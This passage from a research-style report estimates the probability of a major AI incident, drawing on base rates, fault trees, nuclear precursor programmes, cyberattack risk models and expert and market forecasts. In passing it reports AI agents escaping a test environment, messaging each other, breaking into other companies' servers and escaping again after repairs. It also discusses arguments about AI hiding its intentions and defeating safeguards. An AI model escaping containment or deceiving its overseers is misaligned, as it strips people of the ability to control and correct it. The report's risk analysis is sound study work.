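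That year ended just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the NCSC reached a similar conclusion about the autumn. Attackers had begun to use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to probe a target for weaknesses. Security testers had developed these programs for authorised attacks. Attackers reportedly used one of them, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC found the agents worked faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly than people, but exploited no new weaknesses. It concluded that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

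This is reassuring about what defences can do, but many organisations still neglect the basics. The agency was largely describing attacks on organisations like these. The agents are also easy to detect at present because they make so many attempts, but the NCSC warns that this may change if developers make them stealthier. One of its senior officials expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

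#### The PHP flaws as a test

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested how well defences work against new weaknesses. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that PHP handles web requests one after another in the same process and cleans up between them. One flaw let an attacker start the clean-up while the data was only half ready, by uploading a file of a carefully chosen size. The other left data from one visitor's request where the next visitor could read it. Together, they could let a stranger run commands on a website without a password.

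The PHP project released fixes on 21 October, but details of the flaws had already leaked. Governments and universities took websites offline as a precaution, and attempted attacks soon numbered in the millions. Yet on 26 October SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation. Attacks had worked on decoy servers, which one researcher had configured to be easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

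The security company Dream soon reported that Chinese hackers had combined the PHP flaws with a separate Linux flaw and taken over 25 servers, some allegedly belonging to organisations affiliated with the US government. The campaign had begun on 23 October, three days before SC Media's report. About a month after the fixes, Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* still described this as the most serious known intrusion through the flaws. In late November researchers disclosed another flaw, which reopened a similar route of attack, according to Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026). On 24 November, The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the new flaw in a real attack.

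There was real exploitation, but nothing close to a major incident. Fast patching was part of the reason. The web host OVHcloud reports that it protected more than six million sites and wrote its own fixes for eight old versions of PHP that had no official fix. But patching can't fully explain the result. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that 32.5 million PHP services still ran vulnerable versions almost a week after disclosure, about three-quarters of those whose version was visible. The true share is probably lower, because some Linux suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number.

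Another defence probably gave unpatched servers much of their protection. Modern operating systems place programs at random locations in memory, so an attacker has trouble knowing which address to target. A researcher quoted in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) thought this was partly why early attacks failed, but expected attackers to get better at defeating it. By late October the security company Trail of Bits reportedly had a version of the attack that worked reliably on ordinary servers, but did not release it.

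In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small amount of known damage doesn't show that it did, because the emergency patching and shutdowns may have prevented more.

If defences are the main reason no undisputed disaster has happened yet, a major incident is most likely at an organisation with old equipment and few security staff, such as a water company or a small hospital. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably from hostile states. Defenders also have far more flaws to fix than before. According to figures that The Blaze quotes, the public register of software vulnerabilities took more than 18 years to reach its first 100,000 entries and added another 100,000 in the first 322 days of 2026.

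### Harm that nobody has noticed or traced

A clean record can also reflect slow reporting. OpenAI, for example, took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, says that "confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later". One form of the PHP attack copied passwords from a server's memory without running any code, so some victims may never learn that they were attacked.

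Stolen passwords can also cause harm long after the theft. Infosecurity Magazine describes an attacker who read more than 3.2 million records at Zeabur, a software hosting company, using administrator credentials that Zeabur had failed to replace after an incident in August. If someone uses a password stolen in October to shut down a hospital in 2027, investigators may never connect the shutdown to the theft.

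A major incident would be hard to hide, but AI's role in it might go unnoticed. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and researchers still disagree about whether it began with a laboratory accident. It could be even harder to establish whether AI helped design a virus. Harm spread thinly over many chatbot users falls outside the definition of a major incident anyway.

A forecaster can allow for missed incidents by counting fewer clean years. If there is only a 60% chance that people would recognise a major incident as one and blame AI for it, four clean years count as 2.4. Under the flat prior, the chance of a major incident in year five then rises from 20% to 29%, while the chance of a recognised one stays at 20%. This explanation therefore matters much more for questions about what has happened than for questions about what the public will know.

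### Luck

If major AI incidents happen at the rates that other technologies suggest, four years without one does not take much luck. Luck is an important explanation only if the true rate is several times higher, and the best evidence for a higher rate is how narrowly people escaped worse outcomes.

The PHP flaws are a good example. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but did not see it as an immediate concern. The foundation responsible for PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoys on 17 October, four days before the fixes, so somebody outside the project already knew how to attempt the attack. If a criminal gang had built the reliable version before Trail of Bits did, the outcome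 in October could have been much worse.

But some of this apparent luck came from preparation. Researchers found the flaws because they were looking for them, and engineers had added random memory placement years earlier to make unknown flaws harder to exploit. Luck can also explain any outcome after the fact, so a forecaster should attribute the lack of a disaster to luck only where one more ordinary mistake would have caused one. In those cases, despite the clean record, the next two years would be at least as dangerous as the last two, and more so if use keeps growing.

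### Systems that might give no warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, do not find the absence of a disaster reassuring. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill every human would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. They also argue that danger would not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

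They also expect people to learn little from smaller failures. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the fire's probable cause to particular wires and redesign the spacecraft. AI companies cannot explain a model's misbehaviour in that detail, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The public may also stop paying attention, because each attempt by a model to escape is less surprising than the one before.

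The usual reply is that companies will release many weaker models before they build one that can hide its intentions and defeat every safeguard, and some of those weaker models will try harmful things and get caught. The events of 2026 support this. OpenAI's agents left messages to each other and obvious traces on other companies' servers. In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described humanity's response to earlier signs as a "collective shrug", but the Hugging Face attack led to a bill in Congress, a lawsuit and calls from company leaders for a slowdown.

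Much of the reply is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They accept that a clear AI disaster could happen, and expect it to come from a system much less capable than a superintelligence. The no-warning argument therefore changes little when forecasting a major incident, since current systems could cause one, but it matters when forecasting the largest catastrophes. If they are right, years without a major incident are hardly any evidence that such catastrophes are unlikely, and a visible failure that companies fix may even create false confidence.

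### From explanations to a forecast

The explanations for the lack of an undisputed disaster overlap, but a forecaster can still estimate how likely each is to be the main one and how the risk would change if it were. The weights in this table are judgements. The last column gives assumed hazard rates at the end of 2028 as multiples of the present rate, including the effect of growing use.

| Main explanation | Weight | As deployment grows | Hazard rate at the end of 2028 |
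|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption in dangerous work | 30% | Weakens gradually | 2 times |
| People check the work | 10% | Weakens unless reviewers keep up | 3 times |
| Dangerous abilities are new | 25% | Has already begun to lapse | 4 times |
| Easier methods and working defences | 15% | Depends on who adopts AI faster | 1.5 times |
| Unnoticed or untraced harm | 5% | Little change | 1 time |
| Luck | 15% | Little change, but the rate is already high | 1 time |

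Slow adoption gets the most weight because it applies to accidents throughout the four years. The recency of AI's abilities comes next because it explains the timing of the rise in attacks. With these inputs, the hazard rate rises on average to about 2.3 times its present level. Defences are the only barrier that could plausibly become much stronger as AI improves, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC expects AI to become the best defence against these attacks eventually, but thinks the necessary programmes will take time to mature.

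The clean record can help to show whether barriers are strong or we have been lucky. Suppose, using invented rates, that we would expect 0.05 major incidents a year if barriers are strong, and 0.5 a year if they are weak and the clean record is luck. The chance of four years without a major incident would be 82% with strong barriers and 14% with weak ones. The record is therefore about six times as likely if barriers are strong, a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in both explanations should now put the probability of strong barriers at 86%.

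The forecaster puts a 14% chance on the lack of a disaster so far being luck. The chance of a major incident in the next two years is 63% if it was luck and 10% if barriers are strong, so the overall estimate is 17%. More than half of that comes from the possibility of luck, so being fairly confident in the barriers is not enough to make the forecast low.

This result depends on treating all four years as equally informative. If only the past year counts, because earlier systems could not have caused a major incident, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. Confidence in strong barriers is then 61%, and the two-year estimate is 30%. If all four years count but an inquiry finds that an AI system was a main cause of the Minab strike, the record contains one major incident, and confidence in strong barriers drops to 38%.

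Near misses can also change how confident we should be that the barriers are strong. If we also assume that the break-ins and escapes of 2026 were three times as likely under weak barriers as under strong ones, the original odds of 6 to 1 in favor of strong barriers fall to 2 to 1, or 67% confidence. The right factor depends on how many safeguards still stood between each near miss and serious harm.

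## Estimating the chance from causal pathways and near misses

Nuclear engineers routinely judge how many safeguards stood between a near miss and a disaster. They break the disaster into steps, estimate how likely each step is, and multiply the probabilities. The same method can work for AI because the early steps, such as an agent breaking into a network, happen far more often than major incidents. A forecaster has some evidence about those steps even if no AI failure has yet caused a major incident.

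### Fault trees and event trees

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways to map the steps. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and works forwards through what might follow.

Suppose a hospital group fears that a faulty AI agent will destroy all its patient records. In a fault tree, this happens only if the agent deletes the live records and the backup is useless, either because the agent can delete it too or because it was already corrupt. As invented figures, take a 2% chance a year that the agent deletes the live records, a 10% chance that it can delete the backup, and a 5% chance that the backup is corrupt. Assume these are independent. Either problem is enough to make the backup useless, so we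 add their probabilities and subtract the chance of both, which gives 10% + 5% − 0.5% = 14.5%. Losing all the records requires both the deletion and a useless backup, so we multiply those probabilities, which gives 2% × 14.5% = 0.29% a year.

An event tree for the same hospitals would start when the agent deletes the records. It would branch according to whether staff notice within an hour, whether the backup works, and whether the wards can run on paper. Each branch ends in an outcome, from an afternoon of disruption to several deaths, with its own probability. A fault tree suits a forecast of one defined event, while an event tree is better for seeing how much harm a familiar kind of failure could cause.

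### How the Reactor Safety Study fared

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied fault trees to nuclear meltdowns, of which there were almost no past cases to count. MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and Saul Levine of the US Atomic Energy Commission led the project, which took three years and cost $3 million. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the earlier commission as regulator, some officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters. The study had little data, but its executive summary presented very low probabilities with great confidence.

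After Congressman Morris Udall wrote letters of complaint, the regulator appointed a review group in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary's "soothing tones". The regulator accepted these findings in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* (1979). It told its staff to use such methods with caution. One official later recalled a chilling effect.

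The accident at Three Mile Island began ten weeks after that policy statement. It supported the study's account of how accidents happen more than it supported the reassuring tone. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and the accident involved both a leak through a stuck valve and operators who misread it.

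Whether the probabilities were too low remained in dispute. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report on reviews by the Lewis group and by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study most likely overstated the risk and could have understated it by at most a factor of four. The industry had an interest in that conclusion. This history suggests that a pathway model for AI is more reliable for identifying weak points than for producing one precise probability.

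### Turning near misses into a rate

The Lewis group also recommended using the study's methods to analyse warning events at real plants. After Three Mile Island, the regulator set up a programme to do this, described in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts enter the failures from an actual event into a computer model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. If they find faulty equipment that did not cause a shutdown, they calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was faulty.

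An event with at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage is generally a "precursor", and one with at least a one-in-1,000 chance is a "significant precursor", which the regulator reports to Congress. The analysts' highest estimate on the regulator's list of significant precursors is 30%, for an event at Rancho Seco, a plant in California, in March 1978. A power supply for some instruments failed, which cut off the main flow of water to the steam generators and shut down the reactor. Faulty readings suggested that a steam generator still had enough water, so the operators were slow to open the emergency supply and the generator boiled dry.

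Adding up such probabilities gives a rough accident rate. The list has seven significant precursors for 1978, and their probabilities add up to 0.34 expected core-damage accidents that year. Rancho Seco accounts for nearly nine-tenths of this total. Another of the seven occurred at Three Mile Island, in the reactor that partly melted 11 months later. But the programme did not exist in 1978, so its analysts calculated these figures after they knew about the accident.

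The regulator's recent figures show why the severity of near misses matters more than their number. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts studied 24 of them closely and classed nine as precursors, and an inspection identified a tenth. Of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

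A forecaster could try this with AI. Suppose that one near miss in a given year had a 1 in 50 chance of becoming a major incident, and that 20 others each had a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of major incidents is then 0.022, and the first near miss accounts for 91% of it. If the forecaster instead gives that near miss a 1 in 10 chance, the total rises to 0.102. Nuclear analysts can settle such differences partly by running a model of the plant, and operators must by law report what went wrong. AI forecasters have no comparable models, and many companies' near misses stay secret.

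### A worked example

Consider major incidents caused by AI agents that break into computer systems on their own. All the inputs here are assumed:

- Agents carry out 40 serious intrusions a year.
- Of these intrusions, 5% reach a system whose failure could cost $1 billion.
- In 4% of the cases that reach such a system, nobody contains the damage in time.

Multiplying them gives 40 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.08 major incidents a year, or an 8% chance of at least one. If the number of intrusions and the share reaching critical systems both double, the rate rises to 0.32 a year and the chance to 27%.

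Doubling any input has the same effect on the rate, so the input with the widest range of plausible values matters most. The table varies one input at a time, again with assumed ranges.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Yearly chance of a major incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious intrusions a year | 40 | 20 to 80 | 4% to 15% |
| Share reaching a critical system | 5% | 2% to 10% | 3% to 15% |
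| Share of those not contained | 4% | 0.5% to 20% | 1% to 33% |

Containment is the most important input here, and narrowing its range from experience will take a long time. With two intrusions a year into critical systems, a 4% failure rate would produce one uncontained case every 12.5 years on average. Eight contained cases in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%, by the same 5% convention as the rule of three. The yearly chance ranges from 0.2% with all three inputs at the bottom of their ranges to 80% with all three at the top.

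The example also leaves out other pathways, such as criminal use of AI, faulty updates and errors in military targeting. Leaving out a pathway always makes the total too low. If the missing pathways add 0.08 major incidents a year, the chance rises from 8% to 15%.

Treating related steps as independent can also cause errors. Suppose that highly capable agents carry out ten of the 40 intrusions. They reach a critical system 14% of the time, and defenders would fail to contain 10% of their intrusions. For the other 30 intrusions, both figures are 2%. The averages across all 40 are still 5% and 4%, so a forecaster who multiplies them gets 0.08 a year. But the highly capable agents account for most of the intrusions that reach critical systems and are also the hardest to contain, so the true rate is 0.152 a year, nearly twice as high.

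Dependence can also lower the estimate. Power grids and payment networks may have better security teams than most organisations, which would make intrusions there easier to contain. If a common-cause failure makes uncontained cases arrive in groups of four, 0.08 cases a year amount to 0.02 separate episodes a year. The chance of at least one episode in a given year is then 2%, though each is likely to do much more damage than a single case.

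### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025, researchers led by the non-profit SaferAI published an early attempt to apply these methods systematically to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. To choose them, the researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, favoured combinations that had been common in the past, and dropped those that were unrealistic, too similar to others or unlikely to benefit much from AI. The remaining scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

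Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To succeed, an attacker must complete several stages. For each stage, the team asked for the chance of success given that the previous stage had succeeded, which partly addresses the dependence problem.

The team first used historical data and expert review to estimate the risk in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. To estimate how AI changes that risk, they used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 security tasks. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. Estimators then considered an AI that could solve every task up to a given level, and judged how likely an attacker with that AI would be to complete each stage. They also estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts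 and the damage. This method converts a benchmark score into a level of risk, but it relies on judgement because no data connect these scores to success in real attacks.

Nine of the 43 security experts the team invited took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required about 50 estimates from each person. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different experts. It also ran the model on the ransomware scenario for comparison.

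To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly drew random values from the estimators' ranges and multiplied them. Each draw used only one estimator's values, so that a pessimist's high figures for different steps stayed together. This produced a distribution of expected yearly damage for each scenario.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected damage compared with having no AI. The largest increase was for amateur phishing. An AI able to solve all the benchmark tasks raised the risk considerably further. AI increased the risk mainly by adding attackers in some scenarios and mainly by making attacks more successful or more damaging in others.

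In the other two scenarios, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce expected damage. The rationale in the language model's output was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction was an artefact of the language model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the historical estimates. Cutting off rare, very large values lowers an average.

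In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success are each 70% lower, their product is 37 times smaller. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

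The human experts also disagreed with each other, and their estimates of quantities diverged more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert apparently overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave an estimate a third as large. The mean of the experts' combined distribution was above its 75th percentile, so a minority of very high estimates strongly influenced it.

Murray and colleagues say their results are illustrative and not a forecast. Their models estimate total damage in a year, which makes them hard to use for predicting a major incident. For example, ten thousand ransomware attacks costing $200,000 each would total $2 billion without a single major incident. The models probably exaggerate the risk by ignoring how defenders would respond and by assuming that attackers can use AI without safeguards. But they do not cover entirely new kinds of attack, and their "state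 of the art" dates from autumn 2025.

### The worm study

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), addresses single large events more directly. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. The study examines worms that destroy or lock data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

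They identify the main bottleneck as developing an "elite exploit", a tool that can take control of very widely used software without any action by the victim. Their best evidence comes from April 2017, when a group leaked tools of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in both worms, so those attackers could evidently manage the remaining steps. If AI let many more people develop elite exploits, it would remove the main obstacle.

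Their risk model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members are able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one is willing. If, for illustration, each class had a 2% chance of an attack in a year, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Multiplying that chance by the likely damage gives the expected cost of the first major attack. The authors' estimates and those of the people they surveyed imply that widespread access to elite exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to that cost.

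The survey also asked directly about the total risk. In July and August 2025, eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) considered two versions of 2026. In one, AI made no further progress. In the other, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to develop elite exploits within three months, and anyone could download the AI without safeguards.

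| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion, no further AI progress | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same chance if AI enables elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage if AI enables elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

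The two probabilities without AI progress are calculated from the increases that the study reports, 3.5-fold for experts and threefold for superforecasters.

Halstead and Righetti find the survey's figures for damage without AI progress implausible, because they are about ten times what they would expect from history. They count two worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, and put the yearly chance of another at around 13%. That may be too high, because both worms used tools from the same leak in the same few months, which makes them closer to one episode than to two independent events. Counting them as one halves the rate to about 6% a year.

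The survey's higher probabilities apply only if AI makes elite exploits widely available. That condition raises the experts' estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm by 29 percentage points and the superforecasters' by ten. Assuming the condition has a 20% chance of being true in a given year, AI adds about six points to the chance by the experts' figures and two by the superforecasters'. Unlike the threshold for a major incident, the survey counts lost revenue as damage, but a $10 billion worm would probably also do $1 billion of direct damage.

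The study gives the experts' median date for the condition coming true as 2031 in one place and 2032 in another, and the superforecasters' as 2029 or 2030. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. At the time of the survey, AI was good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Given the same flaws in Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced them 181 times.

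This does not establish that AI has removed the bottleneck. None of the Mythos results in the study met the full definition of an elite exploit, and they came from expert teams with large budgets rather than moderately skilled hackers. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a model this capable would meet the condition if people could download it without safeguards. Another assumption is that downloadable models trail the leading closed ones by six to 12 months. If so, a downloadable model this capable should be available by April 2027 at the latest, and may be already. A 20% yearly chance could then be too low.

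The median respondent thought that restricting access to models would reduce the risk, either by keeping them closed with safeguards or by giving defenders a four-month head start. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

### When a near miss should change the forecast

A near miss should raise the forecast if a barrier failed that the forecaster had expected to hold. It should lower the forecast if a barrier held under a real test, or if somebody has since repaired the one that failed.

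The two adjustments are usually unequal. In the worked example, suppose the forecaster's 4% estimate for containment failure carries as much weight as one failure observed in 25 cases. One more contained case would lower the estimate to 1 in 26, or 3.8%, while one more failure would raise it to 2 in 26, or 7.7%.

A near miss is also evidence about how often the earlier steps happen. Suppose that four intrusions reach critical systems in a year, instead of the two the forecaster expected, and that defenders contain all of them. The estimate for containment failure falls to 1 in 29, or 3.4%. But if the forecaster now expects three such intrusions a year, the overall rate rises from 0.08 to 0.10, even though defenders contained every intrusion.

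The Hugging Face attack gives reasons to both raise and lower the forecast. OpenAI's test environment failed to hold its agents, and staff let a suspicious run continue after an alert in June, so a forecaster should raise the estimated chance that agents escape and keep going. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, which is modest evidence that defenders can stop such agents. OpenAI's repairs in early July should not lower the forecast, because the agents got out again within a day. A repair should lower it only if the repair has survived a test or there is a strong technical reason to expect that it will.

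An incident can cause little harm even when the barriers against it fail. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal found no patient records because the portal contained only aggregate figures. The portal's restrictions had failed and the government had noticed nothing. A forecaster should therefore raise the estimated chance of intrusions into government systems, and should not treat the lack of patient records in the portal as evidence that the defences worked.

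WannaCry was a near miss for a much larger incident. About seven hours into the attack, a researcher activated a kill switch that the worm's creators had left in the code. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry or NotPetya could have done around $100 billion of damage in 2017, the threshold for a catastrophe. The next attacker may not leave a kill switch, so this near miss should raise the estimate of how much damage a worm could do. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw WannaCry exploited before the attack, but the worm still spread through computers that lacked it. The company has since stopped installing the vulnerable component by default, which makes a repeat through the same route less likely but does little to stop a worm that uses a new flaw.

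## What experts, forecasters and markets predict, and how such predictions have fared

Forecasters can check an estimate built from base rates and near misses against other people's. Published probabilities of AI doing some kind of harm by about 2030 run from less than 1% to 99%, but much of that spread comes from differences between the questions. The 99% is the forecasting website Metaculus's probability that an AI system will scam at least one person before 2030 without explicit instructions to do so, as reported in the Hawaii Department of Labor's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going* (2026). The lowest figures are for AI killing a tenth of the world's population.

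### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The most useful recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

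If the event happens at all, experts and superforecasters in the survey gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Experts put the chance of it ever happening at 62%, so their overall chance is about 16% by 2031 (62% × 25%) and 31% by 2035 (62% × 50%). For superforecasters, the overall chance is about 18% by 2031 and 35% by 2035.

These products are approximate because the two medians can come from different people. For example, one expert might give 62% for 2050 and a conditional 10% for 2031, a second 95% and 50%, and a third 20% and 25%. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 16%, but the experts' own products are 6%, 48% and 5%, with a median of 6%. If the three pairs were instead 62% and 60%, 90% and 25%, and 20% and 5%, the medians would stay the same but the median product would be 23%. The true figure would require multiplying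 each person's answers before taking the median.

If "by 2031" means by the end of that year, 16% corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.03 a year, or a 9% chance in three years. That is within the range of 3% to 26% estimated from other technologies for a major incident.

The experts' 16% is probably too low for a major incident, because the survey's event has a money threshold 100 times as high, though its death threshold is half as high, which raises the estimate. A cyberattack that killed nobody and did $20 billion of direct damage would be a major incident but would not count in the survey. The higher money threshold matters because respondents most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

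Arvind Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, though he regards probabilities of human extinction from AI as guesses. In October 2026, he and Kapoor republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They added that Narayanan considers the panel extremely valuable and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good.

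### The MIT study of catastrophic risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, reported much higher figures for what looks like a far larger event. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. For 18 of the risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI having dangerous capabilities and 21% for its use in weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective safeguards, both estimates fell to 12%, and all 24 risks remained at 5% or higher.

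"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The numbers match the thresholds for a catastrophe used here, but the study did not require the harm to come from a single event. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms. The experts gave 18% to AI concentrating power in a few hands, which could happen over years without an incident that a forecaster could date. As the paper describes its severity scale, the level below "catastrophic" stops at $10 billion in losses, so a $50 billion cyberattack falls between the two levels.

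The probabilities of the 18 risks can't simply be combined. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they overlapped completely, the overall chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns against inferring a high overall chance, because the researchers didn't ask for an overall estimate and the outcomes are probably correlated. For instance, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit two of the categories.

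The published figures are also means, so a few very high answers can raise them. If nine experts say 5% and one says 80%, the mean is 12.5% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. Any single AI-caused event that killed a million people or did $100 billion of damage would also count in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, where the experts' figures imply about 16% by 2031 for all causes together. That is lower than the MIT study's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks alone. Intangible harm, damage spread over several events, the use of mean estimates and the choice of experts could each explain part of the difference. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* made the MIT figure sound more specific than it was. It opened with a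 "one-in-five chance" of dangerous capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions, and mentioned only further down that financial or intangible harm would also count.

Estimates are much lower for deaths on a global scale. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly, rising to 1% and 5% by 2050. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports similar figures for about a billion deaths, with less than a 0.5% chance by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the autumn that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above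 10%.

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook also covers much smaller disasters, starting at a billion pounds in losses or a thousand deaths, so people will be able to check some of its forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. It is less clear how far that skill extends, because a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does.

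### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus combines forecasts from volunteers. Its question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* comes close to the definition of a major incident. The question is whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, in 2021 dollars, before 2032. The AI must behave unexpectedly, so harm that a person ordered doesn't count, nor does harm from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. The median forecast was once 75%, from 135 forecasters, and by October 2025 it was 80%, from 141.

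An 80% chance over that period corresponds to about 0.26 malfunctions of this size a year, or a 54% chance in three years. When the median was 75%, the mean was 64%, so a minority must have given much lower figures.

Fewer people have answered the version of the question with a higher threshold, at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. The Metaculus median was 25% from 36 forecasters in an early copy and 40% from 41 forecasters in October 2025. In a group that small, the median can move by 15 points when a few people join or change their minds.

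On Manifold, a prediction market, people bet mostly with play money. A share that pays 1 unit if an event happens trades at 0.25 when traders think the event has a 25% chance. Manifold's question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covers a single event and counts each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths are enough. The AI's own decisions or output must directly cause the event, and simple narrow systems don't count. An attack that a person orders and an AI plans would count, but not one where the AI only helps with research.

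About 70 people had traded in this market by late 2025. The prices on two dates show how their expectations changed as time passed without an incident.

| Incident by the end of | July 2025 | 30 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 71% |

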